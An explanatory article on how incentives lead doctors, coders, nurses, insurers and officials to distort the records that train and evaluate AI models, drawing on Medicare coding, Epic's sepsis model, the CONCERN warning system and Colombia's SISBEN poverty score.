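# When the people being measured also write the data that trains and tests AI

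## Why records change when they are used to judge their writers

Many AI systems learn from records that people write at work. Doctors enter diagnoses, paid annotators label sentences and images, and office staff fill in forms and send messages. The writers often have a stake in what they write, because an employer, an insurer or a government uses the same records to pay, rank or blame them. This can change the records even when nothing else has changed, though developers tend to treat them as observations of the world. Economists and psychologists described this effect of incentives in the 1970s, and the best-documented examples come from American health care.

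Sepsis is the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. When a doctor writes "sepsis" in a patient's chart, a coder turns the note into a standard diagnosis code. That code goes on the bill, where it can move the admission into a better-paid category. It also counts towards the hospital's quality score. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, fines hospitals for infections that patients catch during their stay. *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, by Bastani, Goh and Bayati, points out that Medicare cannot observe those infections directly and relies on the hospitals to report them. The code may also end up in a training dataset. Epic, which sells medical-record software to hospitals, built its first sepsis warning model on all cases billed as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan physician who helped lead a test of that model,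 objected in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* that "people bill differently across services and hospitals".

### The true state and the recorded state

The *true state* is what was actually the case, such as whether a patient had sepsis. The *recorded state* is what the writer entered, and it is the only one of the two that a model receives.

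A record can be inaccurate without its writer lying. Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, gives an example from German general practice. A patient's blood pressure is raised, but not enough to need drugs. The doctor has to enter some code and picks the one for hypertension because it is the closest available, justifies the follow-up visit on the bill, and avoids a query from the regional body that handles doctors' payments. In the database, this patient now looks exactly like someone with clear-cut hypertension. This is a mild case of *strategic recording*, in which people change what they write because of how someone will use the record to judge or pay them. Stummer's paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

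Where the record enters a model matters too. The *inputs* are the facts the model receives about a case, such as age, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses. The *label* is the answer it should learn to give, such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis". Developers fit the model on one collection of cases, the *training set*, and check it on another that they held back, the *evaluation set*. The same diagnosis code can be the label in a sepsis model and an input in the formula that sets payments to American insurers, where the label is the cost of the patient's care.

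### How a diagnosis becomes money

American diagnosis records generate income in two main ways. The older is payment per admission, in which Medicare pays a hospital a set price for each stay. The price depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group, a billing category based largely on the codes the hospital submits. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) calls the resulting gap between how complicated the patient was and the group on the bill an "informational wedge".

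The other route is through Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, in which the government pays an insurer to cover each member. A flat payment per member would reward insurers for avoiding sick people, so the government uses *risk adjustment*, paying more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) describes the formula as an ordinary least-squares regression with 115 variables for health conditions. Each recorded condition adds an amount to the payment, which the regulator calculates from how much more patients with that diagnosis cost on average in traditional Medicare, the government-run programme. For some years, a code for diabetes with acute complications was worth about $3,400 a year to the insurer. Insurers do not write most diagnoses, but they can pay doctors according to the codes the doctors assign.

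This is the setting for *upcoding*, recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, than the facts support. The more neutral term *coding intensity* refers to the number and severity of diagnoses recorded for patients of the same health, whatever the reason. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* summarises research by Geruso and Layton, which found that reported risk scores were 6–16% higher in Medicare Advantage without a matching difference in illness.

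### Why a recorded rate goes up

Suppose the hospital recorded 100 cases of sepsis last year and 150 this year, with the same number of admissions. At least three things could explain the increase, and they call for nearly opposite reactions.

The increase may be *misreporting*. In both years 100 patients had sepsis, but this year staff also entered the code for 50 patients who did not. Those 50 records are wrong, so the payer has reason to audit them, and a developer should correct them before training or give them less weight.

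The rise may also be *genuine change*, meaning that 150 patients did have sepsis this year, perhaps because the hospital began taking sicker people. In that case, both years' records are right. A developer who adjusts the data to remove the rise would be removing real cases, and a model fitted to last year's patients probably needs updating. Someone should also find out why more people are getting sepsis.

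The remaining possibility is *fuller recording*. There were 150 cases in both years, but last year staff left out 50 because little depended on the count. In this case, last year's records are the faulty ones. Lowering this year's count to match them would make the data worse, and so would punishing the hospital.

Strategic recording can produce misreporting or fuller recording, and a new payment rule may well cause both at the same site. It may also cause genuine change in what is being recorded. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for Medicare Advantage insurers, who can respond to risk adjustment by treating high-risk members early, which lowers their costs, or by inflating their diagnosis codes. The government wants only the early treatment. In the paper's notation, X\* is the true state and X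 is the recorded one. Genuine modification changes X\*, and X changes as a result, while misreporting changes only X.

Zapzalka and colleagues assume that insurers' records err only in the direction that raises payment, so everyone who has the condition is recorded as having it. This simplification matters to developers because it leaves no room for fuller recording, since no true case is ever missing. They also use traditional Medicare as their source of unmanipulated data because nobody there has an incentive to misreport, but those records may still be incomplete. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) comes with software for simulating diagnosis data that can remove true diagnoses as well as add false ones, so that users can imitate traditional Medicare. If that picture is right, part of the gap between the two programmes comes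 from private insurers recording real illnesses that go unrecorded in traditional Medicare.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two well-known generalisations cover this ground, and people often quote them as if they were the same.

Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in the 1970s about how governments evaluate their own programmes. The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples, taken from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, shows both effects. Some American police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could distort the figure by not recording citizens' complaints until they had solved them. They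 could also corrupt the justice process by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some he had not committed. The medical counterpart of this second effect would be a doctor who orders tests or treatment to support a code.

Goodhart's law is about relationships between quantities, and it grew out of British monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleagues found a fairly stable statistical link in Britain between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this work as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the link for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thought the change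 of regime had led banks to compete for deposits in a new way. He also noticed that in most developed countries the measure that failed worst was almost always the central bank's preferred indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975 he turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote". Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the usual wording, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The shorter version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

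Steele adds that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The Medicare Advantage formula is an example. Its regression correctly estimated the extra cost that went with a certain diabetes code among the traditional Medicare patients it was fitted to. Once the code earns an insurer that sum, doctors have a reason to enter it for milder cases, and the average extra cost of patients with the code falls.

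Neither law has been shown to hold in every case. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and Goodhart's law was a joke based on one episode in monetary policy. The laws can't be used to predict how large the distortion will be or how quickly it will appear, and Campbell thought some indicators, including the US census and the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to it. The laws are therefore a reason to check a particular set of records for distortion, but not to assume it is there.

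### What a model does with the error

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) brought the measurement problem into the debate over medical AI with *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* They pointed out that in health data "neither y nor x is measured perfectly", where y is the label and x the inputs. A model trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify the errors in human judgment that the data contains. Critics of machine learning in medicine had until then mostly worried about whether its correlations were causal and whether they would last.

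A stroke is an event in the brain, but it is recorded only if the patient notices symptoms and goes to hospital, a doctor suspects a stroke and orders a scan, and somebody enters the diagnosis. A model that predicts recorded strokes is therefore partly predicting who seeks care and gets tested. The inputs have the same defect, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor has few recorded conditions and so looks healthy. Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* raises the same problem for heart attacks. Doctors care about a blockage in the coronary arteries, but a dataset contains a blood test or a pattern on an electrocardiogram, and a developer has to decide which of these the model will predict. A model that has learned one doctor's blind spot can also magnify it by applying it to everyone, not just that doctor's patients.

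All of this happens even when every writer is honest and has no stake in what the record says. In strategic recording, the writer gains from recording a particular answer, so the error behaves differently from noise.

An inflated rate does not prove strategic recording, because random errors can also inflate it. Ordinary noise in medical coding is large. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with the codes American doctors use to bill for consultations, reports that two groups of expert coders disagreed on 56% of encounters. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and a clerk gets each record wrong at random with a probability of 5%, then on average 5 ill patients are recorded as healthy and 45 healthy patients as ill. The records then contain 140 cases, which is 40% too many, because there are many more healthy patients than ill ones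 to make mistakes about.

Random errors have no pattern that a model could learn. With enough data, the model's risk estimates run from 5% to 95% instead of 0 to 100%, but it still ranks the patients in the same order.

Strategic errors have a pattern. They tend to benefit the writer financially, which can mean extra diagnoses under risk adjustment and missing ones where an infection brings a fine. They cluster in borderline patients, for whom the code is at least defensible. They also differ between writers, because a hospital with a team devoted to finding billable diagnoses will code differently from one without. And they begin when the writers learn how the record will be used, so data from before and after that date mean different things. A model may have the hospital, the year and the borderline test result among its inputs. It can use them to predict the error, and more data of the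 same kind will only make it better at doing so.

### Why an ordinary test does not catch it

In a second version of the example, there are still 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, but the careless clerk is replaced by one whose hospital gains from the diagnosis. The records now show 150 patients as ill, made up of all 100 true cases and 50 borderline patients who were not ill. A developer trains a model that reproduces these records perfectly and compares it with a second model that somehow flags only the 100 patients who are really ill. *Precision* is the share of flagged patients who count as ill, and *recall* is the share of ill patients whom the model flags.

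| Model | Precision against the records | Recall against the records | Precision against the truth | Recall against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records (flags 150) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Finds only the ill (flags 100) | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The model that copies the records gets a perfect score, although a third of its alarms are false. The accurate model scores lower because it appears to miss 50 cases, so a team that chooses by test score will reject the better model.

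Testing on a random fifth of the patients does not reveal the problem, because the same people wrote those records for the same reasons. Routine data-quality checks miss it too, because such entries are valid, consistent with the rest of the file and administratively correct, as Stummer notes of the hypertension code. The problem shows only in the right-hand columns of the table, and filling them in requires evidence about the true state that does not come from a writer with a stake in the record.

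The same 50 people wrongly recorded as ill give different error rates depending on the definition, so it helps to be clear about which rate is being quoted. Zapzalka and colleagues define the misreporting rate as the share of recorded cases that are false, P(X\* = 0 | X = 1), which here is 50 out of 150, or 33%. They also mention two alternatives. One is the share of well patients recorded as ill, which is 50 out of 900, or 5.6%. The other is the gap between the recorded and true rates of illness, which is 5 percentage points.

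Epic's sepsis model went through a change of yardstick similar to the one in the table. The Michigan researchers set aside the developer's definition of sepsis and used diagnostic criteria from Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, they examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients and found sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709, or 67%. Billing doesn't explain all of these misses, because the two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins, and a model can do badly in a new hospital for many reasons. Singh said, in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the difference lay in the definition, though he considered a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise".

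Epic's newer model uses a different label, Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. A new label does not change the inputs, however, and another Michigan study suggests that the older model's inputs were also a problem. *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, also in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the older model's accuracy as 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the data encoded the clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. If so, part of the model's apparent early warning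 came from what clinicians already thought.

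## Listing who writes each field and what depends on it

Outside researchers found these problems in a model that hospitals were already using. A developer can find many of them earlier by making an inventory of the data before any modelling. This takes no statistics, only a spreadsheet with a row for every input and label, and seven questions to answer in each row:

- Who enters the field?
- Who reads it, including payers, managers, regulators and lawyers?
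- What does the writer gain or lose by the entry?
- Which direction does that favour?
- When did the writer learn of this use?
- What software prompts the entry or fills it in?
- What independent trace of the same fact exists, meaning evidence the writer did not control?

A developer can use the direction of the incentive to decide which records to doubt. If a diagnosis brings in money, the doubtful records are those with its code, and if it brings a fine, they are those without it.

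### A worked inventory for a hospital model

A deterioration model warns hospital staff that a patient may soon get much worse, for example by having a cardiac arrest. One such model, CONCERN, relies mainly on what nurses write. In *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain that the model counts how often and at what hours nurses enter vital signs and comments, instead of using the readings themselves. A worried nurse checks a patient more often than the rules require, which leaves extra entries in the chart. The model also searches nurses' notes for topics such as pain.

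The table shows an example inventory of six fields at an imaginary American hospital, starting with the field its writer can change most easily. A real hospital's answers would differ.

| Field | Who enters it | Who reads it | What the writer gains or loses | Direction favoured | When the writer learned | Software | Independent trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain score | Nurse, after asking the patient | Doctors, ward managers | A high score means a repeat check, but helps to get a doctor to come | Either | Induction training | Reminder when a score is due | Painkillers taken from the drug cabinet |
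| Free-text assessment | Nurse or doctor | Colleagues, coders, lawyers | Protection from blame, support for a bill | Sicker patients, more thorough care | Training, or a colleague's lawsuit | Templates, copying from earlier notes | Orders, readings sent by monitors |
| Time stamp of an observation | Nurse | Ward managers, auditors | Credit for checks done on schedule | The scheduled time | First audit of late checks | Current time as the default | Log of when the nurse typed |
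| Diagnosis code | Coder, from the doctor's notes | Payers, quality agencies | Higher payment, or a fine for some infections | More severe illness, fewer hospital infections | Coders at each rule change, doctors often later | Suggested codes, queries to the doctor | Cultures, scans, drugs given |
| Laboratory value | Analyser, after a doctor orders the test | Doctors, auditors | Nothing from the result, but a test can support a diagnosis or guard against blame | More tests | Arrival of a new protocol | Bundled and standing orders | Laboratory's own log, stored sample |
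| Death record | Doctor, then a records clerk | Civil registry, quality agencies | The hospital's published death rate | Fewer deaths in hospital | First publication of the rates | Menu of discharge destinations | Civil death register |

The pain score comes first because it takes one keystroke and the only other witness is the patient. A false free-text note takes more effort and has to fit with the rest of the chart. Time stamps can also come from the nurse, because nurses often do "back-charting", entering a batch of observations after the event. This is easy to overlook because developers tend to think of time stamps as something the computer produces. Rossetti and colleagues report that clinicians who tried CONCERN in simulations worried about back-charting, and add that software can detect it. A dataset needs to keep both the time the nurse gave for the observation and the time it was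 entered, so that the two can be compared.

A diagnosis code is harder to change because the coder needs support for it in the notes and an auditor may check. But that support is often free text, which is near the top of the table, and a field derived from another is only as trustworthy as its source.

A doctor can't easily alter the laboratory value an analyser reports, but does decide whether to order the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 common types of test. For 233 of the tests, whether one was ordered was associated with the patient's odds of survival, regardless of the result. They could compare the timing of orders with the results for 174 tests, and for 118 of those the timing predicted three-year survival more accurately. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian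 medicine* explains that hospitals take routine blood samples early in the morning, before the doctors' rounds, so a test at another hour often means that someone was worried. The inventory therefore needs one row for the result and another for the order.

The death record comes last because a hospital can hardly record a living patient as dead. But the hospital can influence where people die, and a patient who moves to a hospice the day before dying does not count as a hospital death. The rules for who enters the dataset also matter. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) left out patients receiving comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms. Someone decides which patients those are, so that decision should have a row too.

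An inventory can show how much of a label depends on each field. Wan and colleagues counted a patient as having deteriorated if the discharge record gave death as the outcome or if diagnosis codes indicated a cardiac arrest. Of these 3,420 patients, 3,146 had died and 274 had the arrest codes. About 92% of the positive labels therefore came from the most reliable field in the table, and coding errors could directly affect only the other 8%. CONCERN's developers used a broader label that included sepsis, calls to the rapid response team and transfers to intensive care. The last two are staff decisions, and each would need its own row.

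A field near the top of the table may still be worth using. Wan and colleagues compared a standard score based on vital signs with a model that also used the number of nurses' entries. The F-measure, which combines precision and recall in one figure between 0 and 1, was 0.16 for the standard score and 0.25 for the combined model. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) followed 60,893 hospital stays and found a 35.6% lower risk of death when staff could see the CONCERN score. Dropping every field that a nurse can influence would throw away useful information about patients, so the ranking is better used to decide which fields to check first and most often.

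### The calendar of incentives

"When did the writer learn?" is usually the hardest column to fill in, because a new incentive has at least three dates: an announcement date, a start date, and the date when the people who write the records learn of it. The last date can differ between professions, wards and individuals.

Any statistical test for a jump in the records depends on having the right date for the change. Suppose a hospital announces in March that a diagnosis will count towards its payments from 1 July. It trains its coders at the end of April, and from May the share of patients with the code rises from 10% to 15%. A developer who splits the year at 1 July puts two months of changed records in the "before" data. The average is then 11.7% for January to June and 15% for July to December, so the rise looks like 3.3 percentage points instead of 5. Splitting at the announcement makes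 the opposite mistake, because it puts March and April in the "after" data, before coding changed.

Staff can also become aware of a system after it goes live, or partway through the period a study covers. CONCERN went live on eight pilot units in July 2020 and on 16 more that September. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, began recruiting its users for interviews in December, and some still understood it poorly or felt that nobody had trained them. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* used children's hospital data from 2023 and 2024, but staff used one manual rating of their concern about a patient widely enough only from July 2024, so the researchers limited their comparison with that rating to the last six months.

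It is safest to record all three dates for each group of writers, and to keep records from between the first and last dates separate from earlier and later data. The dates also matter for the model itself. CONCERN's developers built it on hospital stays from 2015 to 2019, before its score appeared on any ward, but its live inputs come from nurses who may know that it uses their charting.

### What Colombian officials knew, and when

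The best evidence that knowledge matters as well as the incentive comes from outside medicine. In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score, SISBEN, to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers asked families about their housing, schooling, work and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers. Local politicians had a stake too, because families who gained insurance might vote for them or their party.

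Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the urban records from 1994 to 2003, which cover about 18 million people. Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. The formula gives points for each answer. In the version that Camacho and Conover reproduce, a cement floor adds about 3.7 points and a dirt floor adds none. Anyone who knew this could lower a family's score from 50 to 46.3, and so qualify it for the programme, by recording a dirt floor instead of a cement one.

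Without interference, the number of people at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next. *Bunching* is a pile-up of cases just on the beneficial side of a threshold. Camacho and Conover estimated the drop in the density of scores at 47, which is roughly how much more common scores just below 47 were than scores just above it. The estimate was 0.02 in 1997, 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001. Every estimate from 1998 on differed significantly from zero, but no earlier one did.

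The researchers' rough estimate is that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the country's health and social security budget. Officials in one municipality had supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, and all of them scored 31. When the researchers recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so most of the cheating was in the answers themselves and checking the arithmetic would miss it.

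Politicians had also taken advantage of the system before 1998, but differently. Many Colombians at first believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before mayoral elections. After the formula came out, those peaks faded and the bunching began. The bunching was worse where the previous mayoral election had been closer, but only in the six months before a vote.

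A recession in 1999 might have pushed families below the line, but it would not explain a sharp break exactly at 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to cheat, show no such break. The evidence that knowledge of the formula led to the cheating is weaker than the evidence that cheating occurred. Ordinary Colombians were also learning during these years that the score was what counted, and the study does not compare municipalities that received the formula at different times. Even so, the incentive alone can't easily explain the sudden change in 1998, because the threshold already existed. A developer who assumed the problem began with the scheme would have treated four years of scores with no visible bunching as distorted.

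Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals also manipulated the second version.

### Reading the documents and asking the staff

Payment rules, bonus schemes, training slides and software release notes contain most of the official dates and stakes. They are easy to collect, and reading them doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. They are much less useful for finding out what people believe. For example, someone reading Colombia's eligibility rules would not have learned that many families thought an interview was enough.

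Interviews can uncover motives that no document mentions. Schwartz and colleagues asked eight nurses and nine prescribers, including doctors, whether they trusted CONCERN. Some of the nurses said they had changed their charting, or would change it, to make the score match their own view of the patient. One said they tried to enter the things that feed into the score but weren't sure they were doing it correctly. None of the prescribers raised the subject. CONCERN's designers had intended it to run on nurses' normal charting, with no extra work.

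People may not admit to something that could get them into trouble, and Schwartz and colleagues note that their participants knew the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team. A question can also reveal how the score works, because a nurse who hears "do you chart differently for the score?" learns that charting affects it. It makes sense to read the documents first, then ask a few people in each role to describe how they fill in a chart on an ordinary shift, while following any rules about what staff must be told. The number of interviews need not be large, since Schwartz and colleagues were hearing nothing new by their eleventh.

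### What inventories tend to leave out

Many inventories list only financial incentives. CONCERN's nurses had no bonus at stake and wanted the score to be right. Danish nurses in *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* likewise described modifying warning scores when the official cut-offs did not match what they saw at the bedside. These changes may make a record more accurate, but they still change what an entry means. The column that lists pay should also include fear of blame, a wish to get help quickly and lack of time.

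Software also shapes what gets recorded, though it is easy to overlook because it has no motives. Rossetti and colleagues mention "hard stops", screens that won't let the user continue without an entry, and "documentation by exception", in which staff record only what is abnormal. With documentation by exception, a blank means "normal", while elsewhere it may mean that nobody looked. The two sites that supplied CONCERN's early data used different record systems. One site produced about 5,600 data points per patient and the other about 1,000, which Rossetti and colleagues attribute to the software. That difference could matter more to a model that counts entries than anything the nurses intended.

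Software can also produce errors that look like cheating. SISBEN's program asked the person entering the data to type in that year's minimum wage, which it used to calculate part of the score. Camacho and Conover found discrepancies in that part of the score in 720 municipalities and could not tell whether people had entered the wrong wage by accident or on purpose.

The other common mistake is to write "hospital staff" in the first column, as if they were one writer. A doctor, a coder and a nurse may all contribute to the same record with different stakes and different knowledge. The same pattern can also come from different people. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found bunching at a benefit threshold in a welfare programme in the country of Georgia, where households were responsible. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover suspected that officials were responsible for the 45,000 identical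 scores, partly because the records named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person for all of them. Before training a model, developers often delete the columns that identify these people. They should keep a restricted-access copy, because without it they may be able to see that a field has changed but not who changed it.

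## How payment and quality targets change recorded diagnoses

The diagnosis code usually affects payment more than any other field in a hospital's data inventory, and many people and programs can add one. Most of them look for conditions that a doctor could have recorded but didn't, so they never have to write anything false. Insurers and hospitals disagree about how often this search adds diagnoses that the facts don't support.

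### How a diagnosis gets added

In Medicare Advantage, a diagnosis can reach Medicare even if the patient's own doctor has never put it on a bill. For example, it might be mild kidney disease that a specialist mentioned in a letter about a 74-year-old woman, and that her own doctor considers unimportant at her age.

Her insurer can pay a company to read her old files, a practice called chart review. The reviewer finds the letter, and the insurer reports kidney disease for last year although nobody has seen her again. Chart review can also remove codes that the file doesn't support, but in 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that more than 99% of the reviews it examined added diagnoses.

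The insurer can also send a nurse to her home for a health assessment. The nurse works through a checklist and records any conditions that come up, usually without treating them. In 2024 the inspector general estimated that insurers had received $7.5 billion for 2023 because of diagnoses that appeared only in health assessments or linked chart reviews, with no other sign of care in that year's records. Most of the money came from home visits. Some of the patients may not have had the conditions, and others may have had them and gone untreated.

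A third route is a prompt on the doctor's screen. Medicare's payment formula counts a condition only if a doctor records it again each year, even if it is permanent, like an amputated leg. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, note that hospitals have long used reminders in Epic's software to get clinicians to add diagnoses for risk adjustment. A reminder may lead the doctor to record a real condition they had forgotten to enter, or to repeat an old mistake.

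Hospitals can add diagnoses to an inpatient's record by sending queries to doctors. Suppose a woman has bowel surgery and her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, falls afterwards. American coding rules don't let a coder record a diagnosis from an abnormal blood test alone, so a documentation specialist, often a nurse by training, asks the surgeon what the fall means clinically. If the surgeon answers "acute blood loss anaemia", the coder can add it as a secondary diagnosis, which may move the stay into a group that pays the hospital more. The rules also require that a secondary diagnosis affected her care in some way, for instance through tests, treatment or extra nursing, but people can disagree about whether it did.

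AI scribes are the newest route to more recorded diagnoses. A scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. The draft may include an old illness that the patient mentioned in passing and that a hurried doctor would have left out. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) describe a second kind of software that then searches the longer note, laboratory results and lists of past problems, and proposes more codes to bill.

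Chart reviews add diagnosis codes that aren't linked to a visit, and patients often receive no treatment for conditions coded during home assessments. Developers should keep any field that shows where a code came from, because without it they can't tell these codes apart once they merge all diagnoses into one list.

### Separating coding from healthier members

Comparing the risk scores of Medicare Advantage members with those of people in traditional Medicare doesn't work as a measure of coding intensity, because people choose which programme to join. If healthier people prefer the private Medicare Advantage plans, their true scores should be lower, so an average similar to traditional Medicare's could hide a lot of extra coding.

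*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) separates selection from differences in recording by looking at everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever programme they were in. Suppose a county has 1,000 people on Medicare with an average risk score of 1.00, and 200 of the healthier ones, with an average score of 0.80, move to private plans. The average among the 800 who stay rises to 1.05, but the county's average is still 1.00 because nobody's score has changed. Now suppose the private plans record the same illnesses more intensively, which raises their members' scores by 10%. Their average becomes 0.88 and the county's rises to 1.016, which selection alone can't explain, however healthy the people who moved were.

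The researchers applied this idea to the years 2006 to 2011, when private enrolment was growing at different speeds in different counties. Where it grew faster, the average risk score for the whole county rose faster too. A year's risk score uses the previous year's diagnoses, so a person who joins a private plan should not affect the county's average until the following year, which is when the rise appeared. The method assumes that people in a county did not become sicker just as they were joining private plans. Other measures of health, such as death rates, showed no sign that they had.

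Geruso and Layton concluded that the same person would have a risk score 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare. The difference was largest in plans owned by doctors or hospitals, which fits the idea that an insurer has to persuade the people who write the diagnoses. They calculated that, without any correction, the difference would cost Medicare about $10 billion a year.

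Part of this gap could still come from fuller recording rather than false diagnoses. Geruso and Layton point out that Medicare overpays either way, because it sets the price of each code using traditional Medicare's less complete records.

### What Medicare pays now

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimated in 2026 that Medicare would spend $76 billion (14%) more on private plans' members that year than if they were in traditional Medicare. MedPAC attributed about $22 billion of this to coding, even after Medicare's flat deduction for coding, and most of the rest to healthier people choosing private plans. Its estimate for coding in 2025 was $40 billion, a figure that the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) still cites against the insurers.

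One reason for the fall is a new payment formula, which Medicare phased in from 2024 and has used in full since 2026. It removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes from the calculation and pays the same for diabetes with acute complications, chronic complications or none, so insurers no longer gain from recording the more severe code that was once worth $3,400. For 2027, Medicare has also decided to stop counting most diagnoses from chart reviews that aren't linked to a visit.

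A developer's calendar of incentives should include all these changes. If the more severe diabetes codes are recorded less often after 2024, patients may be doing better, or people may have stopped looking for those codes.

### Quality targets push both ways

Medicare also cuts payments to hospitals if too many patients return within 30 days of going home. Congress created these penalties in 2010, and they took effect in October 2012, at first for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. To be fair to hospitals with sicker patients, Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number it would expect from the patients' recorded illnesses.

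A hospital can therefore improve its result by recording more illness. Suppose 220 of its 1,000 heart failure patients are readmitted and the formula predicts 220, so the ratio is 1.00. The next year's patients are just as ill, and 220 of them are readmitted too, but coders have listed more of their other conditions, so the formula now predicts 240. The ratio falls to 0.92, and the hospital appears to have cut its readmissions by 8%.

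Ibrahim, Dimick and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Coded Severity With Readmission Reduction After the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, estimated that increases in recorded severity accounted for about 63% of the apparent national fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for the conditions the programme targeted.

Hospitals may not have deliberately increased the number of diagnoses they recorded. Around January 2011, between the announcement of Medicare's readmission penalties and their start, a new electronic standard raised the number of diagnoses that fitted on a claim from about ten to 25. In *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) found that allowing for the new standard reduced the improvement in readmissions for targeted conditions by 48%. If a patient had 14 conditions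 and the old form had room for ten, the new form let the hospital record the other four, and this would have happened without any penalty. A developer who knew only the dates of the penalty programme would probably have concluded that hospitals added the diagnoses in response to it.

A quality target can also lead providers to leave events out of their records. American nursing homes report falls that cause major injuries on a standard assessment form, and Medicare publishes the rates so that families can compare homes. A home that leaves out a fall looks safer. *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) checked the forms against hospital bills. A hospital that treats a broken hip wants to be paid for it and has no reason to protect the nursing home's rating.

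The bills showed 150,828 major injuries from falls among residents between 2011 and 2015. Nursing homes had reported only 57.5% of them. The published rates, which rely on the homes' own reports, do not seem to have become more reliable since. In 2025 the inspector general found that homes had failed to report 43% of such falls. Some omissions may be careless, since staff fill in the form at set intervals and may forget an injury from weeks before, but any omission makes the home's published rate look better.

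Homes also reported a larger share of serious falls among white residents (59.0%) than among other residents (46.4%). If both groups fell equally often, a model trained on the forms would predict a lower risk for residents who were not white, and using it might direct help away from them.

One patient's records can underreport some problems and overreport others. For example, a nursing home may not report an 80-year-old's fall, and the hospital that then treats her may list every chronic illness it can find. Correcting the hospital's record for overcoding would not add the missing fall to the nursing home's.

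### What AI scribes have done to coding

American doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, and the higher levels require notes that show more complicated decisions. A tool that writes longer notes can therefore raise a doctor's income even if every word is true. Dai and colleagues write that the companies that sell scribes first promised doctors less typing in the evening and now also advertise higher revenue.

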